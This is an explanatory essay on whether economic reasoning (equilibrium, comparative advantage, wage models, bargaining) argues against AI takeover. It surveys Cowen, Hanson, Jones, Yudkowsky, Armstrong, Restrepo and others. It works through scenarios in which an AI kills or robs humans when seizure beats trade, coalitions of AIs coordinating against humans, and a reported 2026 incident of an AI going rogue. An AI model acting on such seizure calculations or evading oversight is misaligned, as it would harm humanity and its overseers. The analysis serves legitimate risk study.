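# Equilibrium, competition and gains from trade as economists' reasons to doubt AI takeover

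## What economists asked for in 2023, and the reasoning behind it

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's resources and future against human wishes. It could happen by force, or without violence if AI systems gradually came to own and run most of what matters and humans could no longer take it back. People who warn of takeover usually start from misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals give little or no weight to what humans want. An AI can be misaligned simply by being indifferent to human welfare, without hating anyone. Some economists think the step from misalignment to takeover is too quick. Buyers and sellers who care nothing for each other trade every day, mostly without robbery, so indifference alone cannot explain why someone would rob rather than trade.

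That reply relies on the idea of an equilibrium, a state in which no party can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. Suppose two neighbouring farmers each harvest ten sacks of grain. Either could raid the other's barn and take three sacks, but would lose four sacks' worth in injuries and broken carts. A farmer who alone turned to raiding would end up with nine sacks instead of ten, so peace is an equilibrium, even if the two detest each other. If one farmer grew so strong that he lost only one sack's worth in a raid, raiding would leave him with twelve. Peace would then no longer be an equilibrium, even though neither farmer's feelings had changed. Much of the dispute between economists and those who fear takeover is about which of these two situations a world with very capable AI would resemble.

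### Cowen's request

The best-known request for a formal model came in spring 2023 from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. He was responding to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that under competition, firms and users adopt the AI systems that serve them best, and the systems that spread furthest are those with traits that help them spread. Some of those traits increase the AIs' influence at human expense. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish in the biological sense, which doesn't require bad intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues a few months later, gives a seemingly harmless example. An AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs has behaved selfishly, because humans now have less control over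 AIs' internal workings. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

In a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen called Hendrycks a serious person but said he could not see why Hendrycks found his own paper so convincing. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models, and asked why nobody had applied them here before leaping to "such extreme conclusions". He wanted a model of a decentralised process, in which many separate people recommend and spread the AIs that please them and can write contracts that reward an AI for good work, as employers do with employees. He thought the paper's discussion of decentralisation was thin because it relied on oddities such as a dog that pushed children into the Seine in order to rescue them.

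Cowen attached time limits to the ingredients he proposed for a model. Users would select pleasing AIs "at least in the early days", and contracts would bind AIs "for some while". Hendrycks's worry is mostly about the later period, when humans find it hard to keep control of an ecosystem of competing AIs. A model with Cowen's ingredients could therefore match his expectations for the early period without settling what happens later. This gap is a reason to build the model, which would show when the early period ends and what ends it, but it isn't evidence for either side.

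In May Cowen repeated the demand on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, and it became a slogan. According to the episode description, which he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too ready to give up freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the podcast. Cowen said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, but after some twenty years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at a model, dislike it, and watch researchers test it against data. "Show us your models", he said, so that people could see the assumptions and discuss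 them.

Economists asked for stated assumptions that others can attack, and for tests against data. Any careful writer can meet the first request. The second is much harder, because no AI takeover has happened before. One critic asked what data anybody could have used, ten million years ago, to test a model in which the descendants of chimpanzees endanger the descendants of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. The comparison is a good argument against demanding a fitted model like those of epidemiology, but a weaker one against demanding stated assumptions, which economists routinely provide for events that have never happened.

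### Hanson's "lawful capitalism"

Cowen had asked for a model without offering one. Robin Hanson, also an economist at George Mason, came closer to describing what such a model might contain. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, which Quillette published in April 2023, he wrote that the most likely AI future "looks like lawful capitalism". In that future, many organisations supply many AIs, and the best AI in each area has many rivals of similar ability. Law and competition push the suppliers to make their AIs behave civilly and give customers what they want. If an AI's values turn out wrong, its makers and customers bear most of the loss, so they have a reason to monitor it and to test it in unusual situations, especially for deception. The worst failures would resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from the owners of a firm. Hanson wrote that such events are bad but usually do not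 harm the rest of the world. For those that would, he was willing to extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. Cowen quoted the passage on Marginal Revolution, in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk*, and called it "common sense throughout".

Hanson expected readers to object that AIs are too unlike people for economics to apply. He answered that most economic theory is already about abstract agents, the players of game theory, who always make the best possible move. That is a fair defence of the method, and an advanced AI may well fit the description better than any human does. But it doesn't support the conclusion that AIs will be peaceful, because an agent that always makes the best move will steal whenever stealing is the best move.

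Hanson considered a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes other assets besides the AIs' own freedom. Most humans might then die by violence or starve for lack of wealth. He said such revolutions have happened before and remain possible with or without AI. Any coalition that believes it has enough force for the moment might try one. Today's working adults, for example, could kill the retired and take their savings. According to Hanson, economists think threats of legal punishment and social disapproval are the main deterrent, though many people would say that workers care about the old and that AIs may not. He added that people also fear being victims of a later seizure, even if they took part in the first, because the first is hard to organise but makes the next one easier.

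All of this requires someone who can punish offenders. Workers who robbed the retired would face the police, the courts and many other workers with living parents. Workers also expect to grow old, so they have a stake in the safety of old people. An AI would share that stake only if it expected newer systems to displace it. Hanson's account is therefore strongest where the power to use force is widely spread. He assumed it would be, because most innovation has been incremental, even in the industrial revolution, and single inventions have rarely changed everything at once. These are good generalisations from history, but they need not hold for a technology that might speed up its own development.

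Hanson also distinguished a slower path from the violent ones. AIs might gradually grow richer relative to humans because they are more patient, more productive or better protected against theft. Humans could then live comfortably but no longer be at the centre of their civilisation. Hanson noted that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earn their position under today's rules. Whether it counts as takeover depends on whether humans accepted the change and could still reverse it, and lawful capitalism as he describes it guarantees neither.

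### Four expectations

Out of these writings, and out of what other economists and their readers added later, come four expectations about a world with very capable AI:

- Many AI systems of similar ability, with different owners, would compete and hold each other in check, so that none could seize much without meeting resistance from the rest.
- Conflict would be costly. Fighting destroys some of what the parties are fighting over and the attacker may lose, so even a strong AI should prefer a settlement.
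- An AI far abler than any human would still gain from trading with humans, because its own time and hardware would have better uses than the work humans could do for it.
- Property rights would hold, because AIs would need secure ownership and reliable contracts among themselves and would not want to put them in doubt by robbing humans.

No single person made all four arguments in this form in 2023. Cowen and Hanson both discuss competition. Hanson discusses the cost of conflict in terms of punishment and fear of sequels, while the more precise argument, that there are bargains both sides prefer to a fight, comes from the theory of war. The property rights argument draws on Hanson's point about sequels and, less directly, on Cowen's remark about contracts.

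Cowen's April post does not use comparative advantage, the textbook argument for gains from trade. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner does, and even a party that is worse at making everything has a comparative advantage in something. Hanson wrote that in recent centuries people have usually done better by trading with enemies than by trying to destroy or isolate them, but this was a historical observation, and he derived no theorem from it. Others raised comparative advantage, including readers who thought the first formal replies to Cowen had left it out.

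The expectations also depend on one another. An AI without rivals risks less in a fight and has less need for a property system that other AIs respect. If competition fails, the case against takeover depends much more on gains from trade.

### The models that came back

Some people answered Cowen that models already existed. Commenters on the forum post cited the work of Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who breaks the path to catastrophe into steps and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the probabilities are judgements, and the calculation doesn't include agents responding to each other's choices, which is what an economist most wants to see. Another objector held that any modelling at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", the phrase Friedrich Hayek used in his Nobel lecture to criticize economists who imitate physics.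 One reader built a small simulation anyway, in which alignment rises at first, then falls rapidly once the AIs' skill at deception exceeds the human capacity for oversight. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported in the same thread that the two agreed it was cool but "not actual evidence".

A more direct answer appeared in 2024, as a "basic economics-style model" for sceptics with a background in economics. It begins with the standard textbook account of exchange. There are *n* consumers and *m* goods. Each consumer starts with some of every good and always prefers more to less. Everyone trades at market prices, nobody can spend more than their own goods are worth, and in equilibrium the amounts people want to hold add up to the amounts that exist. Then comes one change. Consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI, and before trading opens it picks a number *k*, either 0 or 1. If *k* is 0, it trades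 like the others. If *k* is 1, it kills them and takes what they own. Its budget is

(1 − *k*) × (value of its own goods) + *k* × (value of everyone's goods).

According to the theorem, there is always an equilibrium in which the AI chooses *k* = 1, and no other equilibrium gives it higher utility. The proof is a few lines long. After the seizure, the AI holds every unit of every good in the economy. Trade can never leave it with more of any good than exists, and the AI always prefers more, so no peaceful outcome can be better for it. For example, if it starts with half of all the grain and half of all the steel, trade might get it a better mix of the two, but seizure gets it all of both.

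Its author admitted that adding the option to kill felt almost like cheating. Economic models normally leave out predation, so the peace in them is little evidence of what an agent able to rob its trading partners would do. The example makes this clear and meets Cowen's request for visible assumptions. It falls far short of showing that takeover is likely, because its assumptions remove all four expectations. There is only one AI, so no rival resists. Seizure uses up no resources and always succeeds. The economy has no production, so the AI gains the humans' stock of goods by killing them and loses no future work. No property system outlives the theft, since the thief is the only party left. A reader soon proposed putting production back in, so that the AI would have something to lose.

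The paper's replies to expected objections were less formal than its theorem. One objection was that rival AIs would keep each other in check. The paper argued that AIs which each wanted humans gone would find a way to coordinate and divide the gains, especially with only a few leading laboratories. The model doesn't support this argument, because it has only one AI. The paper was more optimistic about an AI with modest goals, which would gain nothing by taking more if its own share was enough to satisfy them, but predicted that less restrained AIs would outcompete it.

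### Growth against risk

Economists have also written formal models of AI catastrophe, but most of them answer a different question. In the clearest, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones of Stanford (2023) asks how long a society should run a technology that makes it richer every year but might end it in any year. In his model, AI raises consumption at a rate *g*, say 10% a year, and has a chance *δ* of ending humanity, say 1% a year. Whether another year of AI is worth the risk depends on how much people value a year of life. From the sums Americans give up to avoid small risks of death, Jones takes that value today to be about six times a year's consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their lives. Society should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches *g*/*δ*, which here is 10.

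How far off that point is depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption, the value of life climbs slowly from 6 to 10, which takes a 55-fold rise in consumption and 40 years of AI. The best plan in the model then carries a risk of extinction of about one in three. If people tire of consumption somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the best plan is 4.5 years of AI, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% risk. Medical advances that lower ordinary death rates can make larger risks worth taking, because they add years of life, which are also what extinction would take away.

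Jones then doubles the yearly risk to 2%. The ratio *g*/*δ* drops to 5, below today's 6, and the right course under either assumption is to stop at once. This result depends on a number that Jones himself calls "completely made up". He means the values as illustrations, and later in the paper he looks for ways to avoid picking one. Earlier work that he surveys has the same structure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, lets the risk rise with total consumption and fall with spending on safety. No AI in these models decides whether to trade with humans or rob them. The risk is an assumption put into the model, and the four expectations are claims about what that assumption should be. Jones's model is useful to someone who has already decided what to think of those claims.

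### What Cowen has said since

In Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective* (2025), Cowen was still asking people worried about AI to go through peer review and develop a literature, as climate scientists did. He said that, as far as he could tell, they were still refusing. He had offered to referee for free and was waiting to be asked. He also said that neither market prices nor, for the most part, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) supported the worriers' view, and he put the burden of proof on the worriers.

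Cowen's position does not come from doubting the technology. In 2026 he joined hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures in a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution discussed the statement on the Cato Institute's podcast episode *AI*, where his host remarked that the signatories' first concrete warning was about lost jobs, ahead of cyberattacks or military misuse. Cowen also expects economics itself to change. In March 2026 he announced a monograph whose last chapter, according to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), is about why marginalism will dwindle. Marginalism is reasoning from small changes in costs and benefits, and it is what economists have in mind when they speak of incentives. In *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, Kling quotes him as writing that empirical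 work is becoming detached from that kind of intuition. The case against takeover relies on such intuitions, so his forecast, if right, should lower confidence in both the sceptics' informal arguments and the simple models offered in reply.

By September 2026 Cowen's request had changed. The Hugging Face hack, which involved OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face, had happened that summer. Cowen described it as an episode of a powerful AI going rogue and called for a coordinated national and international effort to limit such episodes. But he also complained on Marginal Revolution of "metaphors and insinuations and random anecdotes of AI terror, not numbers", and asked for estimates of the damage, ideally tied to market data. According to figures he got from an AI model, large cybersecurity firms lost 8 to 10% of their value after the news and had regained most of it by early September.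 He suggested that the fall might have been larger if AI were about to do truly terrible things. In another post that month, *How are the market valuations for the U.S*, he noted that funds of American insurance shares had risen 12 to 14% since the start of May, against about 7% for the whole market.

Unlike a model, a price sums up what investors believe without showing why they believe it, so nobody can inspect the assumptions behind it, which Cowen had wanted to do in 2023. These prices are also hard to interpret. A wave of AI attacks could hurt a security firm by discrediting its products or help it by bringing in frightened customers. An investor who bets that everyone will die benefits only if prices fall early enough to spend the winnings. A simpler difficulty is that someone who expects AI to become immensely powerful can expect large profits first and disaster afterwards. The journalist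 Matthew Yglesias (2026) wrote in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, along the lines of "buy Nvidia", and that it had paid off well.

Cowen anticipated such replies and asked whether the people making them would also ignore a 90% fall in the market. They would not, so calm markets must be some evidence too. That evidence is stronger against slow, visible damage, which investors would see coming, than against a sudden takeover.

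The hack changed at least one economist's view. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) wrote that he had long been on the optimistic side and had argued for waiting until evidence of harm appeared. After reading an analysis of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, he concluded that the evidence had arrived, much faster than he had imagined, and that there were no good options for dealing with it.

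## What trade theory proves about dealing with a far more productive partner

The hope that a far more capable AI would rather trade with humans than rob them draws on a theorem that David Ricardo published in 1817. Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about what it implies for a partner that can multiply its own labour and might take what it wants without paying.

### Hotdogs and buns

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of AI catastrophe for many years and thinks comparative advantage would protect nobody from it. He nonetheless gives a good example of how it works in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. These are the hours of labour they need:

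| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at everything, but both countries can still save time by trading. Suppose Freedonia spends 8 hours baking 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, which it would have needed 9 hours to make. Freedonia saves an hour. Sylvania spends 15 hours making the extra hotdogs but avoids 20 hours of baking, so it saves five hours.

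The swap works because the two countries have different opportunity costs, meaning they give up different amounts of one good to make the other. Making a hotdog takes Freedonia as long as baking 2.25 buns, and takes Sylvania as long as baking 1.5. Both countries gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, and Yudkowsky's price is 2.

To prove this in general, suppose a country needs *h* hours to make a hotdog and *b* hours to make a bun, and a hotdog trades for *p* buns. A country that buys a hotdog works *p* × *b* hours to pay for it and avoids *h* hours of work, so it gains if *p* is below *h*/*b*. A country that sells a hotdog works *h* hours and receives buns that would have taken it *p* × *b* hours to make, so it gains if *p* is above *h*/*b*. If the two countries have different values of *h*/*b*, any price between those values leaves both better off.

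The proof depends only on the ratios. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both goods, its ratio would still be 2.25 and the same swap would still help both sides. This is why economists don't think a huge gap in ability makes trade pointless. But Freedonia's saving would shrink a thousandfold, from an hour to 3.6 seconds. The theorem guarantees a gain but puts no lower limit on its size.

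The relative size of the two economies also affects who gets the gain. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) notes that when one country is very large, it makes both goods itself and its own costs set the price. In the example, the price would be 2.25 buns, and Sylvania would get the whole benefit. That is good for Sylvania as long as Freedonia can only trade. It also means that a vast AI economy would lose almost nothing if its human trading partners disappeared.

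### Adding the option to take

In the example, Freedonia can trade with Sylvania or leave it alone. Either way, Sylvania continues to exist and keeps its land, ovens and workers. Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic depends on everyone's labour continuing to exist, and he cites horses after cars arrived and Native Americans after Europeans arrived as counterexamples.

In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, uses numbers to compare trade with the missing option, taking the partner's resources. A human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make a hamburger and the same to make a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The human makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, twice as many as the human could have made with the same energy. The AI uses 10 joules to make the two hamburgers, which is 10 fewer than it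 would need to make the video itself. But if the AI took the human's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

Suppose that an AI that attempts seizure and fails loses only the trade it would otherwise have made. If the attempt has a probability *p* of success, it is worth *p* × 10,000 joules on average, while trading is worth 10 joules. The AI does better by attempting seizure whenever *p* is above one in a thousand.

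Armstrong writes that the AI would try to rob the human even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success, if the human could make a hundred videos a day and the universe lasted only for that day. A hundred videos use a million joules. If a failed attempt ended all trade for the day, the AI would lose the 10 joules it saves on each of the hundred videos, and the threshold would still be one in a thousand. Armstrong's figure follows if the AI loses just 20 joules by failing, which is the energy it uses to make one video for itself. For that to happen, the human would have to miss a single sale and then resume trading with a partner that had just tried to rob them.

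His remark that the AI would accept worse odds as the history of the universe lengthens depends on the same assumption. If failure ends trade for good, a longer future increases the gain from success and the loss from failure in the same proportion, so the odds the AI would accept don't change. Greater efficiency makes it accept worse odds whether or not failure ends trade. An AI ten times as efficient would save 1 joule per video by trading and still gain 10,000 by seizing, so it would try with a one in ten thousand chance of success.

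The example leaves out police, rivals and the damage from a fight, so its figures are not estimates of how tempted a real AI would be. If the AI also lost 10,000 joules of its own when it failed, it would need slightly better than even odds, and nearly all of the deterrence would come from that penalty, since the trade adds only 10 joules. Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have protection, but that it gives almost no protection to people who have none.

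Armstrong's example also treats everything the human has as energy the AI can use. He accepts that nations are different, since much of a country's value lies in its population and infrastructure, which an invader needs time and effort to win over or rebuild. An AI's incentive to seize people's resources therefore depends on how much those resources are worth to it, compared with what it gains from people's work. An AI that needs skilled human cooperation has far less to gain from seizing resources than one that needs only land and electricity.

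### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky uses the comparison between resources and work to argue against a popular reason for optimism. Some technology enthusiasts say superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability, would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky imagines AIs that surround the Sun with collectors and would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of their energy to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire, is $77. Yudkowsky reasons that the AIs wouldn't leave the gap merely because they could spare the energy, just as Arnault doesn't give a stranger $77 merely because he can easily afford it.

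To pay for the light, humans would have to use it to make something the AIs valued more than what the AIs could make with it themselves. Comparative advantage gives no reason to expect this. Sylvania can pay for buns with hotdogs, but the theorem doesn't show that the Sylvanians could afford the rent if Freedonia owned their land.

Readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare something for strangers would have been right. One added that humanity would be asking to keep what it already has, which may be easier to grant than a gift. Others cited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who thinks that AIs might care slightly about humans, and that this could be enough when keeping humans alive would take so few resources. Yudkowsky replied that Arnault would of course spend $77 on something he wanted, and that whether he wants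 it matters far more than how rich he is. The objections are reasonable, but they make human survival depend on what the AIs care about, not on trade.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight, and he expects competition to produce one. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods and lived contentedly off one small solar panel, he argues, the company would consider it a failure and build another. This is plausible for the AIs that companies sell, but it doesn't show that any of them would be free to build around the Sun.

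### Why a wage can be too low to live on

The theorem guarantees that both sides gain from a trade, but not that a person will earn enough to live on. Suppose a person needs 10 units of energy a day for food, heat and shelter, and can write either 6 reports or 12 letters in a day. An AI worker uses 2 units a day, including the energy for its hardware, and can write 60 of either. The person gives up half a report for every letter and the AI gives up a whole report, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters.

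Now suppose there is only one AI worker, nobody can build another, and customers pay 5 units for a report. Whenever the person writes 12 letters, the AI has time to write 12 more reports, which bring in 60 units. The AI's owner could pay the person up to 60 units a day, six times what the person needs to live.

If anyone can run another AI worker for 2 units a day, the person's wage collapses. An extra AI worker writes 12 letters in a fifth of a day, so nobody will pay a person more than 0.4 units to write them. The person is as capable as before, still has a comparative advantage in letters and can still find work, but earns a twenty-fifth of what it costs to live. The AI's time was valuable in the first case because there was only one AI, and time it spent on letters was time not spent on reports.

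The 10 units of energy that keep the person alive for a day could instead run five AI workers, which would write 300 letters compared with the person's 12. AI owners could outbid the person for energy, and for land that could hold either wheat or a data centre. Someone who owns land or has savings can live on those instead of wages. Charles Dillon writes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that no "iron law of economics" ensures that there are as many jobs as people who want them, or that those jobs pay above any given threshold.

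### What the recent models find

Matthew Barnett makes the formal case for very low wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, and Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI. Barnett starts from a standard equation in which output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

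output = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. AI that can do everything a worker does counts as additional labour. For illustration, take *a* = 0.6 for labour, *b* = 0.3 for capital and *c* = 0.1 for land. If labour grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by only 37%, because land is the only input that hasn't grown.

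Barnett thinks the larger fall is possible in the near term because AIs might multiply faster than the factories and roads they would work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. He also thinks new technology could keep wages rising for many years. He is pessimistic about the long run because he expects physical limits to slow innovation, after which scarce land and energy would push wages down. Even 1% productivity growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an economy of humans alone, wages cannot stay below subsistence because workers die and labour becomes scarce, but with AI workers, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below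 subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

These odds are judgements, not results of the equation. The equation's result also depends on how one classifies AI. If AI remains a tool that people must operate, it counts as capital, and more of it raises wages, as machines have done since the Industrial Revolution. But if machines that work alone become productive enough, their owners may stop investing in the tools that human workers use, and wages can then fall towards zero even when land is plentiful.

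Restrepo reaches a milder conclusion about wages. In his model, either people or computing power can do any kind of work, and replacing a worker takes a fixed amount of computing power for each kind. The total supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, and live performance probably is not. AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. If some bottleneck tasks were left to humans alone, as Ricardo's theorem might suggest, the limited human workforce would stop the output of those tasks from growing, which would hold back the rest of the economy.

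A worker in such a job earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If a nurse does work that would otherwise occupy a hundred chips, the nurse earns what those chips would earn in their best other use. The wage could be good, but it stops growing with the economy. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at up to 10^18 operations a second and the possible long-run total for machines at 10^54. On those figures, labour's share of income would be less than one part in 10^26.

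Total wages do not fall below today's level in this model. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before, so a competitive market must pay them at least as much as they would make there. Individual workers' wages can still drop suddenly when AI takes over the last task they were needed for. He concedes that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. This dependence on scarce resources is the main difference between his result and Barnett's. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, likewise find that fixed resources such as minerals can halt growth and make wages collapse. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that wages and land rents together would rise even if it didn't. People would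 receive those rents as landowners, which assumes that their property is safe.

Restrepo's result also weakens the claim that gains from trade would restrain an AI. Suppose all work is bottleneck work and workers earn exactly what the computing power to replace them would cost. If the workers vanished, the AI economy could spend their wages on computing power and produce as much for itself as before. People would still gain from working, but nobody else would gain from employing them. Restrepo, who is writing about work, not takeover, ends by observing that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

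In the model in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), humans and powerful AIs do not trade at all. Each agent, human or AI, has some money and chooses how to divide its spending between others' products and its own. It loses the money it spends on others unless they spend it back. If two agents buy only from each other, each holds half the money in the long run. If one of them instead bought only its own products while the other kept buying from it, it would end up with all the money. Buying from the other is therefore worth it only if a dollar spent that way brings at least twice the benefit of a dollar spent on one's own products, and this must be true for both agents.

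Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two less capable humans, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. In equilibrium the two groups don't trade, because the AIs never buy from the humans, and the humans would run out of money if they bought from the AIs. This is consistent with Ricardo, because the model fixes how much benefit each seller provides per dollar, whereas in Ricardo's setting a human with no customers would lower the price until somebody bought. The result applies to markets where prices cannot adjust enough, and we can infer little from it about other markets.

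No agent in any of these models can seize anything. Barnett and Restrepo study competitive markets, Korinek and Suh study growth and wages, and the agents in the 2026 model choose only how to spend their own money. A person whose wage falls below subsistence still owns a house and savings, and humans whom the AIs ignore can keep trading with one another. So the models can show how far the value of human labour might fall, but not whether an AI would then respect human property.

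### The best case for human work

Defenders of comparative advantage know that cheap AI could lower wages, and some explain what would prevent it. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people may keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, provided that something limits the amount of AI without also limiting humans. A shortage of computing power would do this, as would legal limits on the land and energy that data centres can use. AI would then be like the single AI worker with too many reports to write, whose time stays expensive because it always has more valuable work to do than writing letters.

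A May 2026 article on Econlib, a website about economics, compares AI to a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire who could wind yarn faster than an apprentice but left the winding to the apprentice to spend more time at the loom. The article accepts that comparative advantage does not settle how the gains are divided, and that wages would fall if computing became cheap enough. It responds that computing may be approaching physical limits. Chip components now repeat about every 48 nanometres, and the smallest possible transistor gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, from which the article concludes that density could improve 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and chips can shrink in two directions, so the same figures would allow a nearly 20,000-fold improvement. Even if density reached a hard limit, people could still make more chips.

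Current numbers give Smith's argument some short-run support. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once. The world has more than three billion workers, so these agents' time would still be scarce. But the same chips could run billions of agents on more efficient open models, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At this rate, scarcity could protect wages for some years, but it is a poor basis for long-run predictions unless governments impose it.

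Another defence is that AI may not fully substitute for people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's work. Tasks people find effortless, such as walking through a cluttered room and picking something up, often take far more computing power than mathematics. If automating essential physical work takes enough computing power, people keep doing it for a long time and keep a positive share of income. They keep that share indefinitely only if computing power stops growing or machines can never do the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that the real limit on growth will be the cost of having humans check what AIs have done. People would then specialise in setting goals, verifying results and taking legal responsibility. Such jobs depend on human owners and courts who want a person to answer for the outcome. An AI that had escaped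 human control would not need anyone to check its work on humanity's behalf.

Restrepo doubts that a preference for human contact would reserve much work for humans. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless system as skilled as the best therapists. Some patients surely would, just as people still pay to watch humans play chess even though engines beat every human player. If humans own the AIs and grow rich from them, they can spend some of the money on human performers, teachers and cooks, however cheap the AI version is, so this preference can preserve some human work even if AI labour is abundant.

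People who own capital may not need wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become much better off through investments and other income. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this forecast, but it is consistent with the economics. These people's safety would depend on their property rights, though, because they would own a great deal and an AI would hardly need their work. In Armstrong's terms, that is the case where an AI gains the most from seizure and loses the least trade.

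Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, objects to Smith's argument more generally in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. He thinks the theorem depends on simplifications that fail in a world of very strong AI. One is that trading costs nothing, and a long-running argument about ants shows why this matters.

### Trading with ants

People who fear takeover sometimes argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. The usual answer is that an AGI with better things to do could still find small and weak partners useful. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of that answer.

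Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, argued that ants could do useful work for humans, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing other insects off crops, or carrying glue into cracks that no human hand can reach. She estimated that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and guessed that $5 would be enough to hire them. They might then clean the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a human cleaner would. Nobody hires them because nobody can tell them what to do or what they would get for it. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, and she thinks this is the most important difference between our position with AI and ants' position with us.

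This is a good answer to the idea that great power makes trade impossible. It is a weaker answer to the worry about cheap AI labour, as Grace partly acknowledges, because ants can do things that humans cannot, whereas AIs may eventually do everything humans can. One reply to her listed conditions for trade besides communication. The ants would have to keep their bargains and do some useful job reliably, and humans would have to lack any technology that did the job with fewer resources. A superintelligence would probably lack such technology only for a while, since it would keep improving its machines. Usefulness also does not always lead to trade. Beekeepers get honey and pollination by calming bees with smoke, taking their honey and replacing it with cheap syrup.

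Even a partner who understands the offer takes time to instruct and supervise. In Armstrong's example, the AI saves 10 joules on each video it buys. If it uses more than 10 joules explaining the task and checking the result, it does better to make the video itself. As the AI becomes more efficient, the possible saving shrinks, but the human still reads and works at the same speed. A worker who damages the project one time in a hundred may do more harm than the work is worth. An AI might be very good at giving clear instructions, which would reduce some of these losses, but it can do less about human slowness and mistakes.

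Grace also suggested paying ants to leave the house, perhaps with a plate of honey in the garden. None of these objections applies to that bargain, because the ants wouldn't have to do any work. They would be paid to stop causing trouble, and a homeowner would pay at most what it costs to get rid of them some other way. Humans who could damage data centres or power lines could offer an AI a similar bargain, even if their labour had become worthless. The price would depend on how much trouble they could cause and how cheaply the AI could stop them, not on comparative advantage.

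## Bargaining theory and whether the cost of war would keep the peace

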